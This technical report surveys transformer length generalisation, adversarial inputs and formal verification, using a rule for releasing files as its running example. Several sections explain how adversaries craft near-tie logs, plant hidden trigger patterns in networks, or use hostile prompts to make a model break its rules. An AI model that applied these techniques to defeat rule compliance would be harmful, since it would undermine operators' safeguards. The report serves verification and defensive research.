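where A is the number of approvals, n is the number of entries, and a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, with a positive. Logs of a length proportional to T² are enough for this class. For a restricted class of two-layer programs with K counts in the first layer, they proved a bound of the form T^(O(K)), in which the exponent grows in proportion to K.

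### Why no formula exists for two-layer programs

Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for every C-RASP program, even among programs with only two layers. Their proof turns Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers, into logs. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution.

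Any Diophantine equation can be broken into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. A log represents the value of x by the number of times the symbol x appears. C-RASP can check the first two kinds of step by comparing counts. Multiplication is harder because C-RASP can't multiply two counts, so the log has to lay out the product in blocks. For 2 × 3 = 6, it is

`xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY`

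There are two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters are separate symbols that help with the checking. At each y, the program checks that the z's outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's. At each Y, and at the end, it checks that the numbers of z's and Z's are equal, so every block must contain as many z's as there are x's. The program also checks that the symbols are in the right order. It needs two layers because it first compares counts at each position and then checks that no position failed.

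The log encodes a whole equation with one section per step, and the program checks that each variable has the same count in every section where it appears. The program then releases the file on some log exactly when the equation has a solution. An algorithm that decides whether a C-RASP program ever releases a file would therefore also decide whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution, and no algorithm can do that. No algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent either, because comparing a program with one that never releases a file would show whether the first ever does. By Chen and colleagues' result, no computable function of c is always a sufficient test length, so N(c) exceeds every such function for some values of c.

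Even when the intended rule is known in advance, passing tests doesn't guarantee that a program follows it on longer logs. A program can follow the majority rule on every log except those that encode a solution to some equation. For example, the smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y at least 1 has x = 1,766,319,049. A log that encodes x² needs more than 3 × 10¹⁸ entries, so a program of modest size could pass every test anyone could run and still break the rule.

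Chen and colleagues' bound for two-layer programs still holds because it covers only a restricted class of programs, which cannot use constant offsets such as "approvals lead by at most four". Yang and colleagues proved that this restriction makes the class strictly weaker than two-layer C-RASP.

The impossibility result also covers transformers with two or more layers that store a fixed number of bits per value but don't round inside attention. No general procedure can take the size of such a model and return a test length that guarantees compliance. However, the result concerns the worst program of each size, and someone would have to design a program like the one above on purpose. A model may learn simple rules easily and still follow them on long logs.

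### Fixed precision makes the length computable but exponential

If the transformer also rounds its attention shares to a fixed number of bits, it can count only up to a limit. Yang and colleagues showed that these transformers compute the same rules as a fragment called C-RASP₊. Programs in this fragment can add counts and compare the total with a constant, but they can't subtract one count from another, so they can check whether there are at least 1,000 approvals but not whether approvals outnumber refusals. Of the five sample rules, only the approval rule is in this fragment.

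For C-RASP₊, testing up to a length exponential in the size of the program is enough. The proof rewrites each count as a chain of statements about the past, so "at least three approvals" becomes "there is an approval, with another before it, and another before that". Because a program's constants are written in binary, the chain can be exponentially longer than the program. If a formula of this kind is true on some log, it is true on one whose length is at most a fixed power of the formula's length. The proof compares two programs by applying this bound to the statement that exactly one of them releases the file.

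Some programs need exponentially long tests. A one-layer transformer with p-bit numbers can follow a rule that requires at least 2^p approvals before a release. With 16 bits, that is 65,536 approvals, and on every shorter log the transformer gives the same answers as a model that never releases anything.

### Fewer test logs, but not shorter ones

Testing every log up to an exponential length takes a doubly exponential number of tests. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) reduces this number to a single exponential. The result covers C-RASP₊ and programs with only one level of counting, so it includes the majority rule.

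A long log can have a short description if each repeated block is written once, followed by the number of repetitions in binary, as in "one million harmless entries, then an approval". If two programs differ, they provably differ on some log whose description is at most a fixed power of the programs' size. The proof turns the programs into a machine with counters and removes the loops from one of its runs. It then puts back a small selection of loops, each repeated at most exponentially many times, so that the counters end at the right values. Since there are only exponentially many short descriptions, exponentially many test logs are enough to tell the programs apart. But the model still has to read each log in full, and some are exponentially long.

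*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) gives bounds that apply directly to transformers with any number of layers. The bounds assume fixed precision and no information about positions, which again excludes the majority rule. If two such transformers agree on all inputs up to a length C, they agree on all inputs. C is the smaller of the values given by two formulas. One formula includes the factor p^(d+1), where p is the number of values the number format can represent and d is the length of the vectors in an attention head. For 16-bit numbers and d = 64, this factor alone is about 10³¹³. The other formula doesn't depend on d, but it grows quickly with the number of layers when the vocabulary is large. Henry and colleagues say that their bounds don't yet give realistic numbers for particular models.

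The main result, on training with random samples, shows why a few long logs can be more useful than many short ones. Suppose a rule requires 15 different sign-offs before a file is released, and each log entry is one of the 15 at random. A log of 15 entries has about a three-in-a-million chance of containing them all, so a training set of short logs has almost no examples in which the file should be released. A log of 50 entries has about a 60 per cent chance of containing all 15.

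The number of samples the bound requires is proportional to 1/a(K), where K is the maximum training length and a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s, with s the number of entry types. With two entry types and C = 20, raising K from 20 to 40 cuts the number of samples by a factor of about 590,000. Raising K further helps much less. If K is below C, the bound guarantees nothing, however many samples there are. Even when K is large enough, it guarantees only that the model is wrong on at most a small share of random longer logs.

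The proof assumes a learner that finds weights by random search or picks any weights that fit the data. In experiments with ordinary training on three families of tasks, longer samples often gave better results for the same total number of tokens, even on inputs five times the training length. Henry and colleagues counted only runs that fitted the training data perfectly, so an operator would also need to check that their own model did.

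Both papers therefore reduce the number of logs needed, but neither removes the exponential length in the worst case.

### Test lengths for a small and a larger rule

In Chen and colleagues' one-layer class, for logs that contain only approvals and refusals, the majority rule is 2A − n > 0 and the 51 per cent rule is 100A − 51n > 0, where A is the number of approvals and n is the number of entries. Their general bound on log length doesn't state its constant, but the exact length for the majority rule is easy to work out by hand. If no constant in a rule exceeds 2, logs of up to three entries are enough to separate the majority rule from every other rule in the class. If the constants can go up to 100, logs of up to 101 entries are enough. The order of the entries doesn't affect the result, so this larger test needs only one log for each combination of A and n, or 5,253 logs in all.

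Larger rules can need much longer tests. For each rule, the table gives a wrong rule that a test should exclude and the length of the shortest non-empty log that excludes it.

| Release the file if | What the program contains | Wrong rule to exclude | Shortest log that excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| approvals outnumber refusals | one comparison | release only if every vote is an approval | 3 entries |
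| the same, and there are more than 1,000 approvals | also a 10-bit constant | never release | 1,001 entries |
| the same, and there are more than 1,000,000 approvals | also a 20-bit constant | never release | 1,000,001 entries |
| the number of presses is odd and at most 50 | 25 separate cases | the same rule without the case of 49 presses | 49 entries |

Between the second and third rows, ten more bits in the program make the necessary test about a thousand times longer.

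The last row is a capped version of the toggle rule. C-RASP can express it, though not the full toggle rule, so the theory predicts that transformers will eventually learn it. In practice, they fail even with a cap of about 50. Zetzsche and colleagues attribute this to the size of the program, which grows in proportion to the cap. Their bound on the number of samples is therefore exponential in the cap, whereas for the rules with a minimum number of approvals it is only a fixed power of that minimum. The failure is consistent with this bound, but an upper bound doesn't prove that so many samples are necessary.

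### What a finite test suite can certify

A single wrong answer proves that a model doesn't comply, but passing every test proves compliance only on the logs tested, unless the operator has other information about the model. Even among short logs, there are too many to test them all. At a million tests per second, testing the 2.3 × 10¹⁵ logs of up to 50 entries would take about 71 years.

If a model makes no errors in a test of 3,000 randomly drawn logs, an operator can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on logs from the same source is below about 0.1 per cent. This bound does not apply to logs longer than those tested.

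To extend the result to all lengths, the operator needs proof that the model belongs to a class with a known N(c), such as one-layer programs with constants up to 100. Tests can't provide that proof, because a simple program and a complicated one can produce the same output on every log tested. A fixed-precision model's architecture and number format limit its complexity, but the test lengths derived from that limit are far too large to use.

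Limiting the length of the logs is more practical. Ordinary software can reject any log longer than those in the model's tests. For some rules, it can instead split a long log into pieces and combine the model's answers. Under the approval rule, the software releases the file if the model would release it for at least one piece, and under the toggle rule, if the model would release it for an odd number of pieces. This doesn't work for the majority rule, because a yes or no for each piece doesn't show how large the majority was.

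Zetzsche and colleagues' result suggests that tests within the limit should include logs with short descriptions, such as a long run of a single entry type followed by one decisive entry. Random sampling almost never produces these. Near-ties at the maximum length are also worth testing, because the 51 per cent rule and the majority rule differ there. A trained model may not behave exactly like any short program, so a model that passes these tests could still make errors on other logs.

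## What happens when an adversary chooses the input

A model can be right on 95 per cent of random logs and still break the rule whenever someone wants it to. Suppose the majority rule applies to logs of 1,001 entries, each an approval or a refusal with equal probability. The result is then 501 to 500, one way or the other, in

2 × C(1001, 500) / 2¹⁰⁰¹ ≈ 5.0%

of logs, where C(1001, 500) is the number of ways to choose 500 entries out of 1,001. A model that fails on all these near-ties and is right on every other log scores about 95 per cent.

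An outsider can create a near-tie on purpose. In a random log of 1,001 votes, the two sides differ by about 25 votes on average. Someone who casts 21 of those votes after seeing the rest can cut the lead to one vote slightly more than half the time. With 61 votes, they succeed about 96 per cent of the time. In longer logs, they need a smaller share of the votes, because the typical lead grows only in proportion to √n.

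### Average error and worst-case error

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two measures of error. In this report's notation, they are

E_avg = average of |f(w) − T(w)| over logs w drawn from the training distribution,

E_max = the largest value of |f(w) − T(w)| over all logs w.

If the answers are 0 and 1, E_avg is the error rate, and E_max is 1 if the model gets even one log wrong. The model in the example has an E_avg of 0.05 and an E_max of 1. Tests on random logs estimate only E_avg, but the robust claim from the first section requires zero error on every log the adversary can produce. The survey predicts that transformers will give mostly exact outputs, with rare but severe failures at decision boundaries, which for the majority rule are the near-ties.

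A failure can also be far from any natural boundary. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) modifies a transformer that follows a rule. Adding one attention head and six numbers per position lets the network detect one pattern at t chosen positions in the input and override the answer when that pattern appears. On all other inputs, the network behaves as before. Each of the 2^t possible patterns gives a different faulty network. A single test input can expose at most one of them, so ruling them all out takes at least 2^t tests.

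With t = 30, a million random tests have only about a one in 1,000 chance of containing a given pattern, but someone who knows the pattern and controls those 30 entries can produce it every time. A small error rate doesn't solve the problem, because a model that is wrong on one in a million of all logs with 40 two-valued entries is still wrong on about 1.1 million logs.

These faulty networks are built by hand, so the proof shows that tests can't rule them out, but not that training produces them. But Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions. Some models passed extensive checks without an error and then made mistakes on a larger test set, and different models often failed on different inputs. Comparing the answers of several separately trained models might therefore catch some of these mistakes.

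### Why a single entry has so little influence

Soft attention makes near-ties difficult because it takes averages. Suppose a head weights every position equally, and approvals count as +1 and refusals as −1. Changing one vote moves the average by 2/n, and in a near-tie the average is 1/n away from zero, so the network must place the boundary between "release" and "withhold" very precisely. The table shows what happens if training leaves this boundary at 0.002 instead of 0.

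| Entries | Distance of a near-tie from zero | Random logs that are near-ties | Random logs the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.0099 | 15.8% | none |
| 1,001 | 0.0010 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 10,001 | 0.0001 | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| 100,001 | 0.00001 | 0.5% | 24% |

An error in the weights that is harmless at 101 entries affects almost a quarter of random logs at 100,001. By contrast, a model that failed only on near-ties would be right on a larger share of random logs as they grew, because near-ties become rarer. At 10,001 entries it would be right on 98.4 per cent of them, above the 95 per cent that Altabaa and colleagues required for a pass on this rule.

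Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that single entries have little influence in entire soft-attention networks, not only in heads with equal shares. The argument goes layer by layer:

1. The attention scores are bounded, so no position receives a share larger than some constant divided by n.
2. Changing one entry can change the vector at its own position a lot. Other positions see that vector only through its small share, so they change by an amount of order 1/n.
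3. In the next layer, each position averages over one vector that changed a lot, with a small share, and many that changed slightly. The result again changes by an amount of order 1/n.

After the last layer, the vector that determines the answer has changed by at most K/n. The constant K depends on the weights but not on the length of the log.

Two long logs that differ in one entry therefore get almost the same output, even if their correct answers are opposite. Hahn measured the effect with cross-entropy, a loss that is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. On a version of the toggle rule, this loss approaches that of a model that uses only the frequency of each symbol. The result limits a model's confidence but not its accuracy, so it doesn't conflict with Chiang and Cholak's construction for the toggle rule. Hahn explained that a limit on accuracy would be hard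 to prove because showing that soft-attention transformers can't evaluate all Boolean formulas correctly would separate TC0 from NC1.

In one later extension, Kövér and colleagues proved a bound of order 1/n for networks with layer normalisation and a positive ε. Each layer of such a network amplifies by a factor of at most 1 + 1/√ε, or about 317 with ε = 10⁻⁵. The bound multiplies these factors over all layers, once for each of the two logs being compared, which gives about 10⁵ for one layer and 10³⁰ for six. It may therefore be too loose to be informative for logs of realistic length, although a real network could lose its sensitivity at much shorter lengths than the bound guarantees.

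The other extension concerns models that attend only to earlier positions, as chatbots do. Hahn's argument fails for them because the second position averages over only two entries, so changing the first entry affects it strongly, however long the log is. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) got around this in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. They proved that for every tolerance τ there is a fraction δ such that changing at most a fraction δ of an input's tokens, while keeping its length and last token the same, changes the model's output probabilities by at most τ. δ depends on the model and on τ but not on the input's length. The proof requires bounded position information and continuous operations, so it doesn't cover layer normalisation with ε = 0.

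This rules out following the latest-switch rule with a fixed level of confidence at every length. If a log has one unlock followed by harmless entries, replacing a harmless entry in the middle with a lock changes the correct answer from "release" to "withhold". But once the log has more than 1/δ entries, the replacement barely changes the output.

Pasten and colleagues also tested language models on a prompt of 190 zeros. They changed randomly chosen zeros, except the last, to ones and checked whether the predicted next token changed. Changing one symbol never altered any model's prediction in 100 attempts, and changing nine didn't alter most models' predictions either. Changes near the end had the most effect. The experiment shows that the models were insensitive to these changes, but it doesn't show that their predictions were wrong, since 0 is a reasonable guess after a few stray ones.

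Sensitivity rose markedly with a variant of attention whose scores grow with the logarithm of the input length. In an input of n entries, an entry with a score lead of s can then get n^s times the attention of any other entry, instead of e^s times. With s = 2, it keeps 99.9 per cent of the attention in a log of 1,001 entries. This helps with the approval and latest-switch rules, where one entry has to outweigh all the others, but not with the majority rule, where every vote must count equally and changing the attention scores doesn't widen a narrow margin.

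### The latest-switch rule on rare logs

The errors that Liu and colleagues found on flip-flop strings in 2023 show how an ordinary test can miss inputs that an adversary could easily supply. Each string contained 256 instructions. In the training data, 10 per cent of instructions were writes and 80 per cent were ignores. At that rate, the probability that 100 consecutive instructions contain no write is about 3 in 100,000. In the sparse test data, where only 1 per cent of instructions were writes, it was 37 per cent. Under the latest-switch rule, anyone who can add harmless entries to the log can create a similarly long run without a switch.

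The researchers tested 10,625 transformers. Error rates varied widely between models that differed only in their random seed, and between stages of one training run. Including rare strings in the training data reduced errors by far the most. Of the 25 models trained this way, 6 made no detected errors, although an adversary could still choose logs unlike those tested. More data of the original kind, longer training and larger networks helped much less. Training the attention heads to focus on fewer positions also reduced errors, but some heads then concentrated their attention on the wrong write.

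*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation. At fixed precision, soft attention can express exactly the same rules as hard attention that breaks ties in favour of the earliest position, and neither can locate the most recent write. The paper adds that position encodings favouring recent tokens may help for this reason. But the result concerns strings of every length, so it can't explain why a particular model fails on one string of 512 symbols and succeeds on a similar one.

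Changes to the attention mechanism have since improved the results. *TRA* (2025), which introduces Threshold Relative Attention, reports 100 per cent accuracy on Liu and colleagues' benchmark across all random seeds. According to the paper, no transformer had fully solved the benchmark before. *PaTH Attention* (2025), which changes how the network represents positions, proves that for any n, some two-layer network of this type has an accuracy above 1 − 1/n¹⁰⁰ on all flip-flop inputs up to length n. The weights may depend on n, and the theorem doesn't show that training would produce them.

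### Inputs outside the theorem's domain

An existence theorem guarantees correct answers only for inputs in a stated format, but a deployed model accepts any text. For example, in *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single transformer that can run any program placed in its prompt. The program, the data and the model's written steps all use the same alphabet of 23 tokens. A separate tokeniser converts the data into these tokens before it reaches the model, and the theorem covers only data converted this way.

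The conversion produces very few of the possible token sequences. For example, it turns the two-bit input 01 into 24 tokens. Of the roughly 5 × 10³² sequences of that length, only two are valid data, one for 01 and one for 10. The theorem doesn't cover the rest, many of which contain tokens that the model would treat as instructions.

*Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2025) proves that small transformers can follow if-then rules exactly on properly encoded inputs of limited length, but also finds that hostile input makes both the constructed and the trained models break those rules. An existence theorem and a successful attack on the same weights can both be correct, because the theorem may cover fewer inputs than an adversary can use.

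An operator can restrict the model's input to the kind the theorem covers. For the file log, ordinary software can create one token per event from a fixed list and keep out all free text. This doesn't work for a chatbot that has to read documents or messages from outsiders, because their text uses the same tokens as the operator's instructions.

### What a prompt can make a fixed model compute

Qiu and colleagues proved that for every computable function, there is a prompt that makes their transformer compute it on inputs of any length, if the transformer may write out its steps. A computation that takes t steps on an ordinary Turing machine takes on the order of t log t written tokens. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a form of hard attention.

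These weights follow the clause rule on every valid input under one prompt and release every file under another. This flexibility isn't a flaw in itself, since an ordinary computer can also run a program that releases every file. The operator's rule is safe as long as outsiders can supply only data, which the tokeniser enforces in this construction. If outsiders can also write part of the program, the theorem doesn't guarantee compliance, because it shows that the same weights can carry out whatever they write.

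Other universality results concern approximation in a single pass. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth sequence functions to within a chosen error, given the right prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that a fixed number of prompt tokens is enough for any desired accuracy if the network uses a specially designed activation function. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) objects that the weights in such proofs are designed for prompting and don't represent the pretrained models people use.

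A model doesn't need specially designed weights to be steerable, however. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that even a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights almost surely has this flexibility. Their prompt stores n sample points x_i with the desired outputs y_i. For a new input x, the attention step approximately computes

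Σ_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2h²) y_i / Σ_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2h²),

a weighted average in which nearby sample points count most and h sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Softmax attention already has this form, so the only task is to find prompt vectors that produce the right scores, and these are solutions to linear equations. More sample points give a better approximation, but inputs with many dimensions need far longer prompts. With ten dimensions, halving the error bound can take about 64 times as many points, even for fairly smooth functions.

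Hsu and Lai's prompts are soft prompts, which consist of arbitrary vectors instead of words, so someone who can only type text can't enter them. The number of text prompts of a given length is also limited. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ different yes-or-no rules for logs of ten two-valued entries, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, fixed-length prompts would have to be at least 66 tokens long for each rule to have its own prompt. But an adversary doesn't need to be able to select every rule, and "always release" is a very simple one.

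Training can make some behaviours impossible to produce with any prompt. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) studies networks trained to predict tosses of coins whose bias varies at random from one sequence to the next. A soft prompt could make such a network predict optimally for a coin with a bias of 0.2. No prompt could make it predict optimally when the coin was equally likely to be either of two particular coins. An ideal predictor treats the prompt as evidence, so after h heads and t tails its belief in a bias θ is proportional to θ^h(1 − θ)^t. This function never has two separate peaks, so it can't represent two possible coins. Changing the network's weights did make it predict optimally in the two-coin case.

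*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within a simplified framework, that if a model shows some behaviour with any probability above zero, there are prompts that bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that makes rule-breaking rarer without removing it would therefore leave the model open to such prompts. The proof depends on assumptions about how a model's behaviours combine, so whether a particular commercial model is vulnerable is an empirical question.

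### A failing input may be impossible to find

Impossibility theorems prove that some input makes the model fail, but they don't show that anyone can find it.

Hahn's proof for hard attention, for example, depends on fixing a small share of the log's entries in a way that captures the model's attention, as does Amiri and colleagues' later proof. Hahn fixes entries at random and uses the Lovász local lemma, a result from probability theory, to prove that the chance of success is greater than zero, so suitable entries must exist. That chance may be tiny, and the proof doesn't identify the entries. Algorithmic versions of the lemma can sometimes find such combinations efficiently, but the theorem doesn't depend on this.

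The difficulty of the search depends on the rule. For the toggle rule, an attacker can change one harmless entry in any log into a press. If the model gives the same answer for both logs, it must be wrong on one of them, and the attacker can tell which by counting the presses.

Unless TC0 equals P, every transformer that meets the theorem's assumptions fails the clause rule on some input. An attacker could find such an input by listing all clause sets in order of length, running forward chaining on each, and comparing the results with the model's answers. This search is certain to succeed eventually, but if the shortest failing clause set is 200 bits long, it may have to check about 10⁶⁰ candidates.

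An operator can't rely on the size of that search for protection. The theorem sets no minimum on the effort an attacker needs, and an attacker who knows a model's likely weak points can greatly shorten the search. For the majority rule, someone who suspects that near-ties cause errors may need to try only a few logs.

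## Verifying a particular trained model

Random tests can miss rare failures, and an attacker may find one first. A guarantee about a deployed model therefore needs a proof about its own weights θ̂. The question is whether any log that an adversary can produce makes this model break the rule:

∃w ∈ A: T_θ̂(w) ≠ f(w)?

If the answer is no, the robust claim from the first section is true. An existence theorem can't provide that answer, because it may be about weights other than the trained model's.

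*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the simpler problem of deciding whether a given transformer accepts any input at all. Verifying compliance often includes this problem, called satisfiability. For example, the approval rule requires the model to withhold the file on every log without an approval. An operator can check this by removing "approve" from the list of entry types and determining whether the model ever releases the file. Verifying the approval rule is therefore at least as hard as satisfiability.

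### How hard the question is

Sälzer and colleagues proved that satisfiability, the question of whether a transformer accepts any input at all, is undecidable for transformers as theorists usually define them, with average-hard attention, position numbers and exact arithmetic. The proof constructs transformers that accept an input only if it describes a valid solution to a tiling puzzle, and no algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether a solution exists. The problem remains undecidable when the network is limited to logarithmic precision. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) cite a 2026 proof that verification is also undecidable for soft attention, even without position information, if the precision is finite but has no fixed limit.

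The question becomes decidable when each value has a fixed number of bits. Position information must then eventually repeat, and Sälzer and colleagues show that this has much the same effect as limiting the input length. But the problem can still be NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time.

Bergsträßer and colleagues studied hard attention that selects a single position. They proved that satisfiability is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. So is deciding whether two such transformers always give the same answer. The difficulty arises because a small transformer can check a very large counter:

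1. The input consists of blocks, each with an N-digit binary number and a symbol. One head looks back at the previous block, and the network checks that the number has gone up by one. This makes a row of 2^N blocks.
2. Another head finds the most recent earlier block with the same number. The network can then compare each row with the row before it.
3. The rows record the steps of a machine that counts with 2^n binary digits, so a complete record needs at least 2^(2^n) rows.

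The size of this transformer grows only as a fixed power of n, but the shortest input it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. That is about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6. A tester who tried only shorter inputs would conclude that the model never releases anything.

The construction needs heads that break ties toward the latest position. If every head attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties toward the earliest, the problem is in NEXPTIME. Transformers restricted in this way can express the same rules as soft-attention transformers at fixed precision, but Bergsträßer and colleagues do not determine how compactly soft-attention models can express them.

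| Transformer | Inputs | Complexity of satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Average-hard attention, exact or logarithmic precision | any length | undecidable |
| Fixed number of bits, repeating position information | any length | in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, any position information | any length | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Single-position hard attention, ties to the latest | any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
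| Average-hard attention, exact precision | up to n, with n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Average-hard attention, exact precision | up to n, with n written as n ones | NP-complete |

Problems that are hard for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so these results don't depend on an open conjecture, unlike the conclusion about the clause rule. But the results describe the worst case for each kind of transformer. A particular trained model may be much easier to analyse, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode such large counters.

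### What a maximum length changes

If logs can have at most n entries, an algorithm can run the model on every log and compare the answers with the rule, so the question is decidable for any transformer that a computer can run. The last two rows of the table differ only in whether they measure running time relative to n or to the number of binary digits needed to write n. A limit of one million takes 20 binary digits to write, and the same running time is much larger relative to 20 than to a million.

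NP-completeness also means that a violation has a short proof, while compliance may not. A single failing log proves that the model breaks the rule, and anyone can check that log quickly.

Exhaustive checking is still practical for very short logs. With five entry types, there are about 12 million logs of up to ten entries, which takes 12 seconds at a million runs per second. Running the model on all of them proves whether the deployed system, including its rounding errors, follows the rule on logs of that length, as long as the system always computes in the same way.

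### Checking a program instead of a network

Jiang and colleagues verify C-RASP programs by translating them into Lustre, a language for embedded control software. A Lustre variable has one value per time step, so it can follow a log entry by entry. The count of approvals becomes

`A = (0 -> pre(A)) + (if entry = approve then 1 else 0)`

where `pre(A)` is the count after the previous entry and `0 ->` sets the starting value. To compare two programs, the translation runs both on the same log and adds a condition that they must agree when the log ends. Kind2, an existing tool for checking Lustre programs, then tries to prove that the condition holds for every log.

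Such a proof can work by induction. Suppose one version of the majority program keeps separate counts A and R and releases if R < A. Another keeps a single number D, which goes up at each approval and down at each refusal, and releases if D ≥ 1. The equation D = A − R is true before the first entry, and every entry preserves it, so the two programs agree on logs of every length. If two programs disagree, Kind2 can return a log on which they give different answers. For example, a log with a single approval distinguishes the majority program from a version with A and R swapped.

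The tool can't settle every case, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary C-RASP program ever releases a file. Jiang and colleagues tested it on two tasks across 18 languages, with a limit of 300 seconds. In minimisation, a search proposes programs smaller than a given one, and Kind2 checks whether they are equivalent to it. In constrained learning, the search looks for a program that fits labelled examples, and Kind2 checks that the program accepts nothing that a partial specification forbids. In both tasks, logs that expose a mistake go back into the search as new examples.

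| | Minimisation | Constrained learning |
|---|---|---|
| Languages completed | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Majority: search + checking | 4.8 s + 19.9 s | 61.4 s + 8.9 s |
| At least one occurrence of a symbol: search + checking | 2.2 s + 12.5 s | 48.0 s + 13.6 s |

A language counts as incomplete if the tool found no fully correct program in time, so the failures may come from the search rather than from Kind2. The second rule in the table is the same as the approval rule. Searching on examples alone reached only 93 per cent accuracy on it, but the search succeeded once Kind2 supplied counterexamples. For the toggle rule, which C-RASP can't express, the best program fitted 83 per cent of the training examples, so neither task could start.

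Proving that a model is equivalent to a program shows that the model follows the intended rule only if the program states that rule correctly. The paper's appendix describes one language as strings with at least one a, but the program printed for it checks for at least one b. The majority program also has its two symbols reversed. These mistakes are harmless in a benchmark, where the letters are interchangeable. For a file log, the same mistake would produce a correct proof that the model releases files when refusals are in the majority.

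All the verified programs came from a random search over program text, not from trained networks. Jiang and colleagues explain that existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for a specific class of idealised transformers. They also trained ordinary transformers on the same kinds of task. On the majority rule, these transformers reached 100 per cent accuracy on strings of up to 50 symbols and 97.7 per cent on strings of 101 to 150. A proof about the C-RASP program does not cover the trained transformers' remaining errors.

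### Proofs about small trained models

If a trained network is small enough, someone can work out what it computes directly from its weights. Consider a one-layer network with one attention head and no position information, trained on the majority rule. Suppose that, after training, a refusal counts slightly more than an approval, so the output has the sign of

A − 1.01R.

The network releases the file if this number is positive. It correctly withholds the file whenever approvals don't outnumber refusals. When approvals do outnumber refusals, the network is most likely to err at a lead of one vote, where the number equals 1 − 0.01R. This is positive when there are fewer than 100 refusals. The network therefore follows the rule on every log of up to 200 votes, and first fails at 101 approvals against 100 refusals.

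The same formula gives the exact error rate on longer logs. With 1,001 votes, the network fails on every log where approvals win by 501 to 500 or 502 to 499, and on no others. These make up about 5.0 per cent of random logs, so the network is provably about 95 per cent accurate at that length.

Proving accuracy is often easier than proving compliance, because the proof can ignore inputs that almost never occur. Take a one-layer network trained to output the largest number in a list. Its head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. If a 63 gets 150 times as much attention as a 62, a list with one 63 and two hundred 62s will still produce the answer 62. Random lists hardly ever look like this. For each wrong answer, the amount X by which it beats the right one is a sum of contributions X_i from the positions, up to a positive factor. If the entries are independent,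 a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, gives

Pr[X > 0] ≤ Π_i E[e^(λX_i)]

for any λ > 0. Adding up these bounds over all the wrong answers limits the error rate without running the model on every list. But an adversary can simply submit the list with two hundred 62s.

For a single head, finding the worst input can also be easy. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, considers an adversary who may replace each token with any other from a list. The head's output is a weighted average of values h_j with weights proportional to e^(s_j), where s_j is the attention score at position j. It exceeds a threshold λ exactly when

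Σ_j e^(s_j) (h_j − λ) > 0.

If the last token is fixed, each term depends on only one position, so the adversary's best choice at each position is the candidate with the largest term. With 1,000 positions and five candidates each, the verifier calculates 5,000 terms instead of checking 5^1000 logs. If the last token can vary too, the verifier repeats the calculation for each candidate last token.

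This shortcut works for a head that reads the input directly. In a deeper network, the vectors that the next layer reads depend on many input tokens, so the adversary cannot choose the best candidate for each position separately.

### Bound propagation

For larger networks, researchers calculate ranges instead of exact values. They start with a set of allowed changes to one input, then compute for each layer a range that contains every value those changes could produce. If "release" scores higher than "withhold" throughout the final range, no allowed change can alter the answer.

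This method, called bound propagation, is sound but incomplete. Any property it certifies holds, but it may fail to certify a true property because the ranges it computes are too wide.

Attention is hard to verify because each position's share depends on all the scores. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly: finding the smallest possible weighted average of fixed values when each score can vary independently within its own interval. It proves that the minimum always occurs when the lowest values have their highest scores and all the others have their lowest scores. After sorting the K values, a verifier needs to check only K + 1 dividing points.

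For example, take two approvals worth +1 each and one refusal worth −1, with every score between −0.1 and 0.1. The smallest possible average is

(2e^(−0.1) − e^(0.1)) / (2e^(−0.1) + e^(0.1)) ≈ 0.24,

so the output stays positive and the answer is certified. In a vote of 501 to 500, however, the certificate already fails if the scores can vary by more than about 0.001 in either direction. Near-ties therefore cause problems for verification as well as for training.

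Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested the method on small image classifiers with one attention layer. In one test, the models distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and an adversary could change every pixel by up to 0.03. On images cut into 16 patches, the method raised the share of correctly classified images with a certificate from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent. The results were much weaker with a feed-forward network after the attention layer. On pictures of clothing, with pixel changes of up to 0.02, the method certified 14.0 per cent of all images, up from 5.6 per cent.

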